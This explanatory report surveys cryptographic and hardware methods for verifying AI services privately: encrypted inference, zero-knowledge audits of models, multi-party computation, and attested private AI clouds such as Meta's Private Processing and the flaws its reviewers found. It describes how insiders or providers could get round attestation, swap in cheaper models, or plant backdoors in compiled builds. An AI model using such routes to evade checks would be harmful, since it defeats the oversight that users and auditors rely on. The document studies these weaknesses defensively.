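On November 30, 2026, the Belgian startup Belfort Labs opened a three-day public test of an encrypted chatbot, Bel-0. The chatbot runs Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Centrum.cz's *Vznikla AI, která dokáže odpovídat na otázky, aniž by je přečetla* (2026) traces the company to a cryptography group at the university KU Leuven.

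Bel-0 produces about 1.7 tokens a second on eight of Nvidia's B200 processors. Clubic's *Ce chatbot chiffré peut répondre à vos questions*, which draws on a report in WIRED, says a conventional chatbot is about 70 times faster and that Bel-0 costs more than 600 times as much to run as an ordinary model. Bel-0 also retains no memory of earlier questions. When a journalist asked where to have lunch in one part of Brooklyn, it listed restaurants all over New York.

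If each of the bank's 10,000 daily requests needed a 200-token reply, the replies would total two million tokens a day. One of Belfort's eight-processor machines could generate about 147,000 tokens a day, so the bank would need 14 of them to run a model much weaker than the ones it uses now.

The server also needs evaluation keys, which let it multiply and refresh encrypted numbers but not decrypt them. These take up about 45 GB per user, and a set takes about an hour to create. For the preview, Belfort therefore gave everyone the same key and stored it on its own server, which means the company could read the conversations. Takvim's *Yapay zekaya yazdıklarınız artık size kalıyor!* reports that the cryptographer Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University called Bel-0 a major technical achievement but thought it much too early for practical use. Belfort plans to design its own chips and, by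 2029, to offer a cloud service that is more efficient than running a model locally.

The gap between encrypted and ordinary computing is wider than Belfort's 600-fold figure suggests when both are measured on the same chip. In *Cerium*'s tests, a single B200 took 241 seconds to process an encrypted 128-token prompt and 0.02 seconds to process it unencrypted, a ratio of about 12,000. Eight B200s cut the encrypted time to 43 seconds. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also puts the gap at roughly four orders of magnitude, and reports that only 20% of the implementations surveyed run a standard model unchanged with the whole prompt encrypted.

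The software is improving quickly. *EncryptedLLM* (De Castro, Escudero and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports running all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B on one H100, an older Nvidia processor. This was 4.51 times faster than an earlier method that took 1,652 seconds, but it still took about six minutes for 128 tokens.

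If the bank held its own key, the retention disputes of 2025 and 2026 would matter much less. A court could still order the provider to store the bank's requests, but the provider could store only encrypted text.

However, the bank cannot tell from the encryption which model answered. Belfort's server could run a cheaper model on the same encrypted question, and Bel-0 provides no proof of which model ran. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes two protocols that provide some assurance about the model by adding a few extra tokens of computation to a privately processed request.

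### An alert that only the customer can read

A provider could also run its misuse scanner on the encrypted text, but the verdict would be encrypted too. Only the holder of the secret key, normally the customer, could read it.

Unlike the systems in the earlier sections, this one lets the bank control which answers the provider can read, even if the bank can't see the query. The provider could still secretly change the query from cyber misuse to political affiliation, but it would get an encrypted answer that it could not decrypt. Before passing on any answers, the bank would still have to check them against the conversations behind them, since the provider could label the result of the political query "cyber alert".

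A dishonest customer would have even more freedom than under OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, because it could read the alert and tell the provider that there was none. The provider could ask for a proof that the customer had decrypted the verdict correctly, but if the customer refused, the provider would still not know whether there had been an alert.

A provider could instead act on the verdict without ever seeing it. Suppose the scanner's encrypted output *f* is 1 for misuse and 0 otherwise, *t* is the model's next token and *u* is a token from a standard refusal, both as numbers. The server can compute

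$$(1-f)\,t + f\,u$$

under encryption. The customer then decrypts either the real reply or the refusal, and the provider does not learn which. This would block individual harmful answers at the price of a second encrypted computation. But the provider could not close the account or notice that one customer had received 300 refusals in an hour.

If the provider held the key, it could read everything, as Belfort can in its preview. An independent body with the key could too, so the bank would have to trust it to open only the alerts. If the bank and that body each held half of the key, neither could read the text alone, but the bank could block an investigation by withholding its half.

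### Turning a claim into equations

The developer in the other example can run the computation on its own machines, so it has less need to hide its data from the computer. But the auditor has no reason to believe the result.

A zero-knowledge proof separates a public statement from a private witness, the evidence that makes it true (*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, 2026). If a developer claims that its model scores 80% on a published test, the statement is the test, the score and a commitment to the model, and the witness is the model's weights. An honest developer can always convince the auditor, while one without a valid witness has practically no chance of doing so. The auditor learns nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the claim.

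The developer first rewrites the computation as equations between whole numbers. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, needed such an equation for rounding. To show that *b* is *a*/*c* rounded to the nearest whole number, they require

$$2a + c = 2cb + r, \qquad 0 \le r < 2c.$$

For 17 divided by 5, the left side is 39, and *b* = 3 satisfies the equation with *r* = 9. Someone who falsely claimed *b* = 4 would need *r* = −1, which is outside the permitted range.

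Running a model takes millions or billions of such steps. The developer packs the numbers into polynomials and commits to them, and the auditor tests the polynomials at a random point instead of checking each step. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at no more than one million points, so with 2²⁵⁰ points to choose from, a false claim would pass with a probability of about 2⁻²³⁰. Random numbers mixed into the polynomials stop the tested values from revealing anything about the witness.

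### ZkAudit, step by step

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built their system, ZkAudit, for cases like that of a copyright holder who wants to know whether a developer trained on her pictures. It works as follows:

1. The developer commits to every training example and publishes the commitments.
2. It uses public random numbers to decide the order of the examples, so that it cannot choose an order that skews the model.
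3. It trains the model one batch at a time and proves that it calculated each change to the weights correctly. At the end it publishes a commitment to the final weights.
4. The auditor sends a function *F*, which is a precisely defined question about the data and weights. The developer computes the answer and publishes it with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

Anyone can check the proofs later without the developer's help. The auditor never receives the data or the weights, so it cannot copy them or have them stolen, though it does learn the model's architecture.

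The researchers tested the method on a small recommender system and on versions of MobileNet v2, an image classifier with a few million parameters. At the precision that kept accuracy within 0.7 percentage points of ordinary training, proving one training step on a single image took 328 seconds, and checking the proof took 10 milliseconds. They estimated that a developer willing to lose up to one percentage point of accuracy could prove a whole training run for as little as $282.

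The cost of an audit depends on what it checks. In the copyright audit, which cost $108, the developer proved that the features of about 1,000 flower pictures were all dissimilar to those of the copyright holder's picture. Another audit checked whether a recommender system was suppressing an item by estimating the item's rank from a random sample. It cost $0.42 for a margin of error of five percentage points and $10.59 for one point, because a margin five times narrower needs about 25 times as many samples. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, tested how the recommendations would change under different inputs or settings, so the developer had to train the model twice.

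### From image classifiers to 400 billion parameters

Proofs for individual answers have since reached much larger models. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models. In June, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reported that the largest model existing systems had handled had 13 billion parameters. By November, the record was 400 billion.

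| System | Model | Proving speed |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Up to 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes for one pass |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens a minute |
| Attestable's prover (August 2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one processor |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | About 111 tokens a second on one H100, in batches of 24 |

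Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, were the first to prove whole replies efficiently. Earlier systems had covered one token or one component of the model. Attestable, an Israeli startup, aims to let AI laboratories prove to outsiders that they keep to agreed security requirements, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable has not named its proof system or published an analysis of how hard its proofs are to forge, so for now a customer would have to take their security on trust.

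The two largest systems make different compromises. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it covers. Sable proves every token of the reply, including the random choices between possible words, but it is not zero-knowledge, so a developer that used it on a secret model would leak the weights after about 20,000 proofs, or two days of the bank's traffic. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, but according to Solberg it checks one token per proof by default, does not check random choices, and would accept a reply that the provider had cut short.

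The proofs from these systems also cover a slightly different model from the one developers normally run. Ordinary AI chips round numbers in ways that vary with the hardware and the batch, but a proof needs exact whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version of the Qwen2.5 model agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The proof applies to the model customers use only if the provider serves them this version.

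Proofs of training have advanced less. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of training a leading model by about 500,000, raising a $100 million run to $50 trillion. They propose a cheaper design in which the developer publishes hashes of its intermediate results during training, auditors record traffic between the machines, and the developer proves only randomly chosen steps. They estimate that this would add 2–10% to training costs and take about three years to develop into a working prototype. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many current ones do.

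*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the training. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts refusals to dangerous requests. The developer commits to the finished model before the auditor reveals the test texts, so it cannot adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves the model's score. Proving the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds for a 512-token text. But the developer sees the test texts, so the auditor cannot safely reuse them on the next model.

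### The missing data and the other model

ZkAudit proves that the committed data produced the committed weights, but not that the developer committed to all the data that influenced the model. If training started from a public model, as in the image experiments, the copyright holder's pictures may have been used to train that public model. The developer could also train on copies altered enough that they no longer count as matches, or on text that another model generated from the protected book. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not protect against manipulated data.

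The gap is wider for a large language model, because a proof of training, which would tie the data to the weights, still takes too much computation to produce. A developer could commit to a clean dataset, train on both that dataset and a million pirated books, and truthfully prove that the clean dataset contains none of the books.

An audit certificate remains valid even if the provider stops serving the audited model to customers. Qu, Sun and colleagues point out in *zkGPT* that a provider can save money by answering with a smaller model. The customer sees only text, so to rule out a substitution, each answer needs its own proof, checked against the published commitment, that the audited model produced it.

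Solberg puts the cost of a proof at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. If all of the bank's requests were that long, proving them would cost $640 a day. The bank could instead wait for the replies and then demand proofs for 100 of them at random, for $6.40. If the provider had used a cheaper model for 5% of requests, the chance of catching at least one would be

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994.$$

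*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits where the parties want to rely on cryptography alone, and sampling for heavy traffic. Weaker proofs take even less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the provider commit to a record of the whole computation and open only the values along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof on a seven-billion-parameter model.

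The bank could also ask for proofs about the scanner. The provider would commit to the classifier and its query, and prove that they produced a particular score for a particular request. The bank would then know that the agreed scan took place, but the proof would not rule out an undeclared second scan.

### Secure multi-party computation

In a zero-knowledge audit, the developer sees the auditor's question. Secure multi-party computation can hide both sides' secrets, because the parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs.

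Suppose three developers want to know how many serious security incidents they had in total, but none will disclose its own number. The first had 7. It picks two random numbers, 52 and 81, then chooses 74 as the third so that their sum, 207, ends in 07. It keeps one of these pieces and sends one to each of the other developers, who split their own numbers in the same way. Each developer adds up the three pieces it holds and publishes the sum. When the three published sums are added together, the last two digits give the total number of incidents, provided it is below 100. No single developer can work out another's number from the pieces it received.

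An evaluator could use the same approach to run a secret test on a secret model, so that the parties learn only the score and the test stays usable for the next model. But multiplying hidden numbers requires the parties to exchange messages, and a model multiplies billions of times. Protecting against participants who cheat adds more traffic. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues roughly estimated that training an image network of just eight layers would require up to five petabytes of traffic, at a cost of $450,000 in network fees.

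| | Homomorphic encryption | Zero-knowledge proof | Multi-party computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays hidden | The customer's text, from the provider | The developer's model and data, from the auditor | Each party's input, from the others |
| Who learns the answer | The key holder | Anyone who gets the proof | Whoever the parties agree on |
| Does it show that the right program ran? | No | Yes | Only in versions that guard against cheating |
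| Cost | About 10,000 times an ordinary run | 41 to 50 times for an answer in Sable; an estimated 500,000 times for training | Up to five petabytes of traffic to train a small image network |

A provider that includes a zero-knowledge proof with its answer still reads the customer's prompt. A bank that wanted both a private prompt and a proof would have to combine two of these methods and accept the computing overhead of both. Enclave-based audits avoid most of that overhead, but they require trust in the hardware.

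### Questions that fit in a program

All three methods compute a function, so somebody must first write the question as a program, which protects the developer well. In ZkAudit, the developer reads *F* before answering, knows that only the answer will be disclosed, and can refuse a function that would output its training data. The bank cannot review its provider's query in this way.

Writing the program takes judgment, though. The copyright audit uses a threshold for how similar two pictures must be to count as a match, and a developer and a copyright holder would choose different thresholds. A proof could cover "cyber misuse" only by relying on a classifier's output, and it would hold even where the classifier was wrong.

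The translation into equations can also go wrong. If a programmer left out the range check in the rounding example, a developer could claim that 17 divided by 5 rounds to 4, set *r* to −1, and produce a proof that every verifier would accept. Somebody has to review the equations as carefully as the program, which few people can do.

Most importantly, a zero-knowledge audit requires the auditor to know what to ask. With ordinary access, an evaluator who notices something odd in a model's reply will try a related prompt, then ask an engineer about the training data, and may find something nobody had thought to look for. In a zero-knowledge audit, the evaluator can get an answer to each question after formalizing it, but the developer will not volunteer the odd reply that would have prompted the question.

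## Private AI clouds: attestation, public software logs and outside reviews

Secure enclaves hide text from the company that processes it, with far less computing overhead than encrypted computation. In 2024 benchmarks of Nvidia's H100 processor, running inside an enclave slowed typical requests by less than 7%. A private AI cloud runs the whole model inside such hardware. The user's device checks the enclave before it sends anything. Requests stay encrypted until they reach the enclave, and the operator's staff cannot read them there.

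The best-known system is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple announced in June 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone to handle. Apple promises that nobody but the user can access the data in these requests, not even Apple. Meta followed in 2025 with Private Processing for WhatsApp. WhatsApp encrypts messages between phones so that Meta cannot normally read them, and summarizing a user's unread messages on a server would ordinarily undo that protection. OpenAI began limited testing of its own system, Private Inference, in November 2026. Other companies can build on OpenPCC, open-source software modeled on Apple's design.

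### From start-up to the first message

The October 2026 version of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) sets out the full attestation procedure, which begins before any user sends a request. Meta's server starts a confidential virtual machine, one whose memory the hardware encrypts. A security processor inside the AMD chip computes a hash, called the launch measurement, of the first software to load: the firmware, the core of the operating system, its start-up settings and a small temporary file system.

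The temporary file system contains the hash of the main file system and uses it to check that system before loading it. The main file system contains a loader that compares each application and AI model with its published hash. A machine with an Nvidia processor also compares that processor's attestation with reference values from Nvidia, and shuts down if they differ. Each layer therefore checks the next, and the first depends on the AMD chip.

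When a user asks for a summary, the phone opens a connection and sends a nonce, a random number used only once. Software inside the virtual machine creates a new key pair for this connection. It then has the security processor produce a report containing the launch measurement, the chip's firmware version, and hashes that cover the new public key, the nonce and the evidence about the other software. The processor signs the report with a key specific to that chip and firmware version.

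The phone then traces the signature to AMD's root key, which WhatsApp's developers built into the app. It confirms that the nonce is its own, that the firmware is recent enough, and that the public key in the report belongs to the machine at the other end of the connection. It also checks that the software appears in a log of published releases and that Meta has not since revoked it. If any check fails, the phone disconnects and sends no messages.

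If all the checks succeed, the phone and the virtual machine finish setting up an encrypted session whose keys only they hold. Apple's devices similarly encrypt each request directly to the public keys of machines that have passed the checks. Such checks can also protect the provider's secrets. In 2025 Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs described a system that keeps both customers' prompts and Anthropic's model weights encrypted whenever they are outside a trusted virtual machine. A key service can release the key to the weights only to a machine with the right measurement, so a thief who copied the stored file could not use it.

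Without the hash of the public key, an operator could show the phone a genuine report from a sealed machine while decrypting the messages on an ordinary server. The nonce stops the operator from reusing an old report.

Sealed memory achieves little if the approved software gives staff another way in. Gruber (2024) quotes Apple as saying it deliberately left out remote shells and interactive debugging, which administrators normally use to look inside a running server. Meta disables them too, and lets a line leave the machine's general logs only if it matches an approved pattern. The list of patterns is part of the measured software, so loosening it would change the measurement.

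### A log with eight entries

Apple and Meta use a transparency log to determine which measurements the phone accepts. The phone accepts any current release that the log contains. The companies could build a list of accepted measurements into the phone's software, but they would then have to update every phone whenever they changed a server.

Most such logs arrange their entries in a hash tree. Suppose the log contains eight software releases with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₈. The log's operator hashes them in pairs to get four values, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes the two together to get a single value, the root, which it signs. To prove that the third release is in the log, it sends the phone only three hashes: *h*₄, the hash *h*₁₂ of the first pair, and the hash *h*₅₆₇₈ of the last four entries. The phone already has *h*₃ from the attestation and computes

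$$h_{34} = H(h_3, h_4), \qquad h_{1234} = H(h_{12}, h_{34}), \qquad R = H(h_{1234}, h_{5678}).$$

If *R* equals the signed root, the third release is in the log, because nobody knows a practical way to find other hashes that would give the same root. Each extra hash doubles the number of entries the proof can cover, so 20 hashes are enough for a log of 1,048,576 entries. At 32 bytes each, they take 640 bytes.

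A similar proof lets anyone who saved an old root check that the newer tree still contains everything in the older one. However, the operator could keep two trees and show one to phones and the other to researchers. To catch this, people who see different copies of the log have to compare roots.

Apple describes its log as "append-only and cryptographically tamper-proof" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Meta's log is simpler. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, signs each new entry with a timestamp and a sequence number that increases by one each time. Meta acknowledges in a footnote that this is not a hash tree.

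Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), who reviewed the system for Meta at the security company Trail of Bits, explain the risk of a log whose entries aren't linked in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*. Cloudflare could give two researchers different hashes for entry 500, and the researchers would find out only by comparing every entry. If each entry included a hash of the one before, they could compare just the latest. Meta answered that an attack would need both companies to cooperate, and that future versions would replace trust in a third party with cryptographic checks. Meta was still using the simple log in October 2026, so WhatsApp users have to rely on Cloudflare's honesty instead of the proof a hash tree would provide.

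### Published software that nobody has read

A log entry is only a hash. It proves that the operator committed to a particular program on a particular date, but someone still has to obtain that program and work out what it does, and a user's phone cannot check whether anyone has done so.

Apple promised to make the software of every production release available for security research. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, it has also released source code for several parts, including the programs that check attestations and filter the servers' logs, and tools for running the system on a researcher's own computer. Apple pays rewards to people who report flaws. Meta releases its programs to "eligible researchers". Meta keeps its AI models and system prompts (the standing instructions to a model) private but logs their hashes.

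Meta may also delay publishing a program, typically for up to 90 days, if the release contains a security fix that another company has not yet announced. The program's hash is public from the start, but until the program itself is published, no outsider can tell whether it also copies messages somewhere. Hess and colleagues applied a standard they call "eventual transparency", which allows malicious code to run as long as somebody is likely to discover it eventually. That should deter a company with a reputation to lose, but it does less for users whose messages leak before the code is discovered.

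The program that researchers have is compiled machine code. Changing a single instruction could be enough to create a deliberate backdoor, and that change would be very hard to find among millions of other instructions. Source code is easier to read, but reading it is only useful if the program was compiled from it. Researchers can check this when the build is reproducible, which means that anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. They compile the source themselves and compare the file's hash with the one in the log.

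When Hess and colleagues examined Meta's system, it had no reproducible builds, which they rated a high-severity problem. They believed a single engineer could have added malicious code that even Meta's own security staff would probably never discover. Meta has since automated its builds, recorded where each component comes from and moved to more open-source software. These steps make it harder for one employee to act alone, but when Hess and colleagues last checked, an outsider still could not rebuild the whole system from source.

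The workload of reviewing each release is another obstacle. Meta releases a new base system about once a week, and each release expires after a few weeks. The Trail of Bits review took 12 engineer-weeks and covered the system at one point in its development. Unlike a WhatsApp user, a bank using a similar service could write its own client and accept only versions that its security team had approved. But if each approval took a month, the version would have expired by the time the bank accepted it. The bank would probably examine the differences between versions and rely on others for the rest.

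A public software log limits what a court or government can do in secret, even if nobody reads it. If a judge ordered an ordinary provider to start recording conversations, the provider could comply without any customer noticing. The operator of a private cloud would have to load different software, and phones would not connect until the software's hash was in the log. Researchers could look for that entry, although it would not reveal the order.

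### What the reviewers found

Meta hired two companies to examine Private Processing before its launch. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. Several of the serious ones would have let attackers, including Meta employees, bypass the protection while every check on the phone succeeded.

| Weakness in early 2025 | What an insider could have done | Meta's change |
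|---|---|---|
| The machine read a settings file after the measurement | Run extra code without changing the measurement | The machine accepts only certain settings and checks their contents |
| The measurement left out tables describing the hardware | Reach protected memory through a fake device | New start-up software compares the tables with a measured hash |
| The phone trusted the firmware's own report of its version | Pass off old, vulnerable firmware as new | The phone checks the version against AMD's certificate |
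| The report contained no nonce | Break into one machine once and impersonate it from then on | Every report includes the phone's nonce |
| The phone accepted entries from any of Meta's logs | Register malicious software in a test log that nobody watched | The phone accepts only named logs |
| The machine did not check the Nvidia processor's attestation | Insert a device that recorded data on its way to the processor | The machine checks it before starting |

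Without a nonce, an attacker could have kept exploiting a single break-in. Breaking into a sealed machine is difficult and may attract attention, so an attacker might manage it only once, perhaps in a laboratory. The attacker could then have taken the stolen key and the old report to any computer, and phones would have trusted that computer with their messages. A nonce would have made what the attacker learned of little use for later connections.

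By launch, Meta had fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four. The other eight were of low or informational severity, and Meta published its reason for leaving each one unfixed. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that secure enclaves can support private AI features, and attributes the problems to implementation gaps that other companies are likely to repeat. This is encouraging about the basic design, but users can infer little about a new service's security from the word "attested" until somebody competent has tried to break it.

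The second company, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on the system, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*. It approved of the overall design but warned about critical dependencies and remaining points of attack. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 21 findings in NCC Group's report. NCC Group (2025) worked mainly from source code under a fixed time limit and cautioned that no such review could be exhaustive.

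Both companies had access that outside researchers do not get, including to Meta's source code and engineers, but both also worked for Meta. The published reports contain unflattering and unresolved findings, which is some evidence of independence, but users still have to trust that the reviewers were competent and that their assignment covered enough. Hess and colleagues did not attempt physical attacks or review software from Cloudflare, AMD or Nvidia.

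Meta has also since changed the system to run its applications in containers, isolated compartments inside the virtual machine that it can update separately. In 2025 Hess and colleagues commented on a plan for this change, though it was outside their main review. They warned that an application able to break out of its container could make the machine issue false reports about what it was running. They recommended several protections, and Meta's October 2026 description includes some of them, such as checking each container's log entry before loading the container.

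### A different key for each customer

Attestation shows that a machine runs the right software, but not why the operator sent a request to that machine. Suppose an insider has secretly compromised one machine in 1,000. If the operator assigns requests at random, each request has a 0.1% chance of reaching that machine. But if the insider can recognize a particular journalist's requests, the insider can send all of them there.

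Apple and Meta therefore try to hide who is asking. Users' phones send Meta encrypted requests through a relay run by Fastly, another internet infrastructure company. Fastly sees the user's internet address but cannot read the request. Meta's gateway receives the request without the address, removes the outer layer of encryption and picks a machine to handle it. Only that sealed machine can decrypt the inner layer, which contains the messages. To limit how much anyone can use the service, Meta issues anonymous tokens, which prove that a request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user without revealing which one.

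Hess and colleagues found a way around this. The phone encrypted the outer layer with a public key that it fetched from Meta's server after identifying itself. The server was supposed to give everyone the same key, but the design did not prevent it from giving each user a different one. The gateway could then identify the sender of a request by which key decrypted it, and route the journalist's requests to the compromised machine. The standard for such relays requires protection against this kind of tracking. The reviewers rated the flaw as medium severity because the insider would still need a compromised machine to read anything.

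Meta now has phones download the key from Fastly, and the app checks that Meta signed it. If Fastly gives everyone the same file, Meta cannot single anyone out. The anonymous tokens had two similar flaws. Meta fixed one the same way and the other by requiring the server to send a mathematical proof that it produced each token correctly.

The remedy depends on Fastly and Meta not working together. Fastly knows the addresses and Meta sees the requests, so together they could match addresses to requests. Hess and colleagues note that contractual obligations, which they did not review, keep the companies from doing so. Users are not parties to the contract and cannot see whether the companies follow it.

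Anonymity can also fail without collusion. Meta's engineers could narrow down a user by region or by the timing of requests, a risk that Meta called difficult to exploit and left unresolved. For some features, the October 2026 design uses the relay only while choosing a machine. The phone may then connect through Meta's own network, where Meta might see the phone's address. In that case, Meta relies on random selection, a minimum number of available machines and strict limits on retries to prevent requests from being steered to a particular machine.

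Random selection protects against targeting better than against exposure over time. A user who makes ten requests a day makes 3,650 a year, so with one compromised machine in 1,000, the chance that at least one request reaches it is

$$1 - 0.999^{3650} \approx 0.97.$$

The insider would see only about four of that user's requests, and could not choose which. That may be acceptable for a summary of a family chat, but a bank that sends 10,000 requests a day would expect ten of them to reach the compromised machine daily.

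### Misuse checks inside the sealed machine

A provider that cannot read requests has to run any misuse check inside the enclave or do without one. Meta runs its checks inside. In the version that Trail of Bits reviewed, a second model in its own sealed machine checked each answer before the user received it. Meta also mentions models that classify what users send, and says the system is designed so that Meta cannot learn the classifications, even from the amount of data passing between machines.

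A classifier of this kind can block an answer, but it cannot alert Meta. The machines keep nothing after a session, so they cannot compare a user's requests over several days. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted logs so they could make that comparison. Since requests are anonymous, Meta would also not know whose account to close. These limits matter little when a model summarizes messages, but much more when it can write software to attack a network.

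Apple's design leaves equally little room for alerts, since the company promises to use the data only to answer the user. Under Anthropic's 2025 design, a classifier that reads prompts would have to run inside the trusted virtual machine or see the text before the customer encrypts it. OpenAI's 2025 plans for private conversations were a compromise. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and a small, vetted team could see only the most serious cases, such as threats to someone's life or cybersecurity threats. The approved software would then include a way for readable text to leave, and the user's privacy would depend on what the classifier counts as serious.

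A private cloud reverses which part of the scan the bank can check, compared with the customer-held logs that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in 2026. On a service built like Meta's, the bank still could not read the classifier's query, and if the operator changed it, outsiders would see only a new hash in the log. But a researcher can examine the measured software, which controls what leaves the machine. If that software has no route for sending out verdicts, nobody receives the result of a scan for political affiliation.

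That assurance holds only if the list includes every way data can leave the system. Hess and colleagues pointed out that encryption does not hide the length of an answer. If a model were trained to give answers of unusual length to messages containing certain words, anyone watching the network could tell that somebody had used those words. They suggested padding answers to standard lengths. Meta agreed that the leak existed but judged its impact low and did not fix it.

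Web search can let more data out of the enclave. If a question needs recent information, Meta's model writes a search query and sends it out in readable form, first to Meta's servers and then to a search company. Meta limits each request to five queries of up to 100 characters each, but 500 characters are enough to name both companies in an unannounced merger. Meta does not attach the user's identity to the queries, shows the user every query and lets the user turn search off, which the bank would probably do.

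### The app, the chip maker and side channels

The user's phone carries out the checks, but Meta writes the app that runs them. An update could weaken a check or accept a different signing key without changing what the user sees. This is less serious than a hidden change on a server, because researchers can download the app and examine its code. WhatsApp also lets users turn on a report that records the attestations and the data their phone sent, which an expert can verify separately, though few people will do so. The bank has more control over the checks, because its own engineers can write the software that verifies the attestation reports.

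The chip maker has the most power in these systems, because whoever certifies the signing keys can fake a report. AMD certifies the keys for Meta's system, and it has no evident interest in reading WhatsApp messages. Apple designs its own server chips and certifies their keys, so the company that users are trying to keep out also vouches for the hardware. Apple accepts outside scrutiny of this process, but its users cannot rely on a separate manufacturer. In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a developer on Apple's forum cites reports that the service now also uses Nvidia hardware in Google's data centers, and asks whether the original guarantees still apply there. If the reports are right, users would have to trust more companies, though no single company would control every part.

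A side channel reveals something about a computation through its outward effects, such as its timing or its use of shared memory. AMD does not claim that its enclaves protect against several kinds of side channel, and leaves software developers to deal with them. Hess and colleagues identified one that may affect language models. The program that splits a message into tokens reads different memory locations for different words, and a malicious host may be able to observe the pattern. They did not test how much an attacker could recover. Meta left the issue unresolved in 2025 and said it would follow the research.

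When AMD fixes a flaw in its firmware, a phone that requires the new version protects its user but cannot use machines that still have the old one. Meta builds a minimum firmware version into the app. After a flaw is discovered but before the update, a machine with the flaw can still pass attestation because it has the firmware Meta intended. Meta says it would consider switching the service off if a flaw weakened its guarantees and no fix were close.

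### Whoever holds the machine

Published research has shown that people with physical access to a machine can defeat its attestation. AMD and Nvidia do not dispute this. They exclude sophisticated physical attacks from the protection they promise for their confidential computing products, and expect locked and guarded data centers to prevent such attacks.

That position makes sense for the customers these products were first meant for. A company that rents computers from Amazon or Google mostly worries about hackers, other tenants and the occasional dishonest employee, and the cloud company's guards protect it against all three. The operator of a private AI cloud makes a stronger promise, that even it cannot read the data. But the operator owns the building, employs the guards and can remove a machine from its rack. The chip makers offer no assurance against a determined operator, so the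 user has to trust what the operator says about its own conduct.

Meta's threat model does not fully deal with physical attacks. Meta states that defeating its attestation is out of scope because it would require collusion with its hardware suppliers, but physical attacks need no help from a supplier. The same document lists physical attacks among the threats, and Meta's defenses against them are data center security, encrypted memory, monitoring of the machines and anonymous routing. Meta runs the first three itself, while routing makes it hard for an insider who tampers with one machine to choose whose messages reach it. Meta also acknowledges that some data inside and between its current Nvidia processors is not encrypted, and points to the chips' packaging and speed as partial protection.

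In early 2025, WhatsApp accepted an attestation report from any genuine AMD chip of the right type, wherever it was, so an insider could have bought one and worked on it undisturbed, without needing one of Meta's machines. Hess and colleagues rated this as high severity. Meta now records the chips it has enrolled and publishes their identities in the Cloudflare log, which the reviewers considered a partial fix. An auditor could one day compare the list with the machines in the building, but the list alone does not show whether anyone has tampered with them.

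For physical security, the reviewers recommended a documented chain of custody for each chip, locked enclosures with numbered seals, and machines that lose their keys when somebody opens the case. Third parties would inspect new hardware and investigate any broken seal. Apple says it already takes similar steps, photographing each server's components at high resolution before sealing the server, fitting a switch that detects tampering, and having an outside observer monitor the process. The observer is valuable because a seal that only the operator inspects doesn't protect outsiders from the operator.

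A bank could avoid the problem by keeping the machine in its own building, or by renting it from a cloud company with no stake in the model. The AI provider would have no physical access to the bank's text. But the provider's model weights would be on a machine it doesn't control, and it would have to trust the bank or the cloud company not to extract them.

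## A co-signed program that does the inspecting: the auditor in a box

On a private AI cloud, outsiders can check which program handles their text, but the operator alone decides what the program looks for. In 2026 Roy Rinberg and collaborators released the "auditor in a box," a prototype that gives the inspected party a say in that decision. An open-weight language model (one whose weights anyone can download) runs in a secure enclave and carries out a plan that both parties have signed. A bank could use such an auditor to limit its AI provider to scanning for cyber and biological misuse. An evaluator could install one at an AI developer to answer the same question every week.

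### A language model as the trusted third party

If two sides could agree on a trusted third party, it could hold both sides' data and return only the answer. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, proposed giving this job to a language model, in an arrangement they call a trusted capable model environment. In their simplest example, two people want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a model, a written prompt, and limits on the inputs (two 32-bit whole numbers) and outputs (the word "first" or "second").

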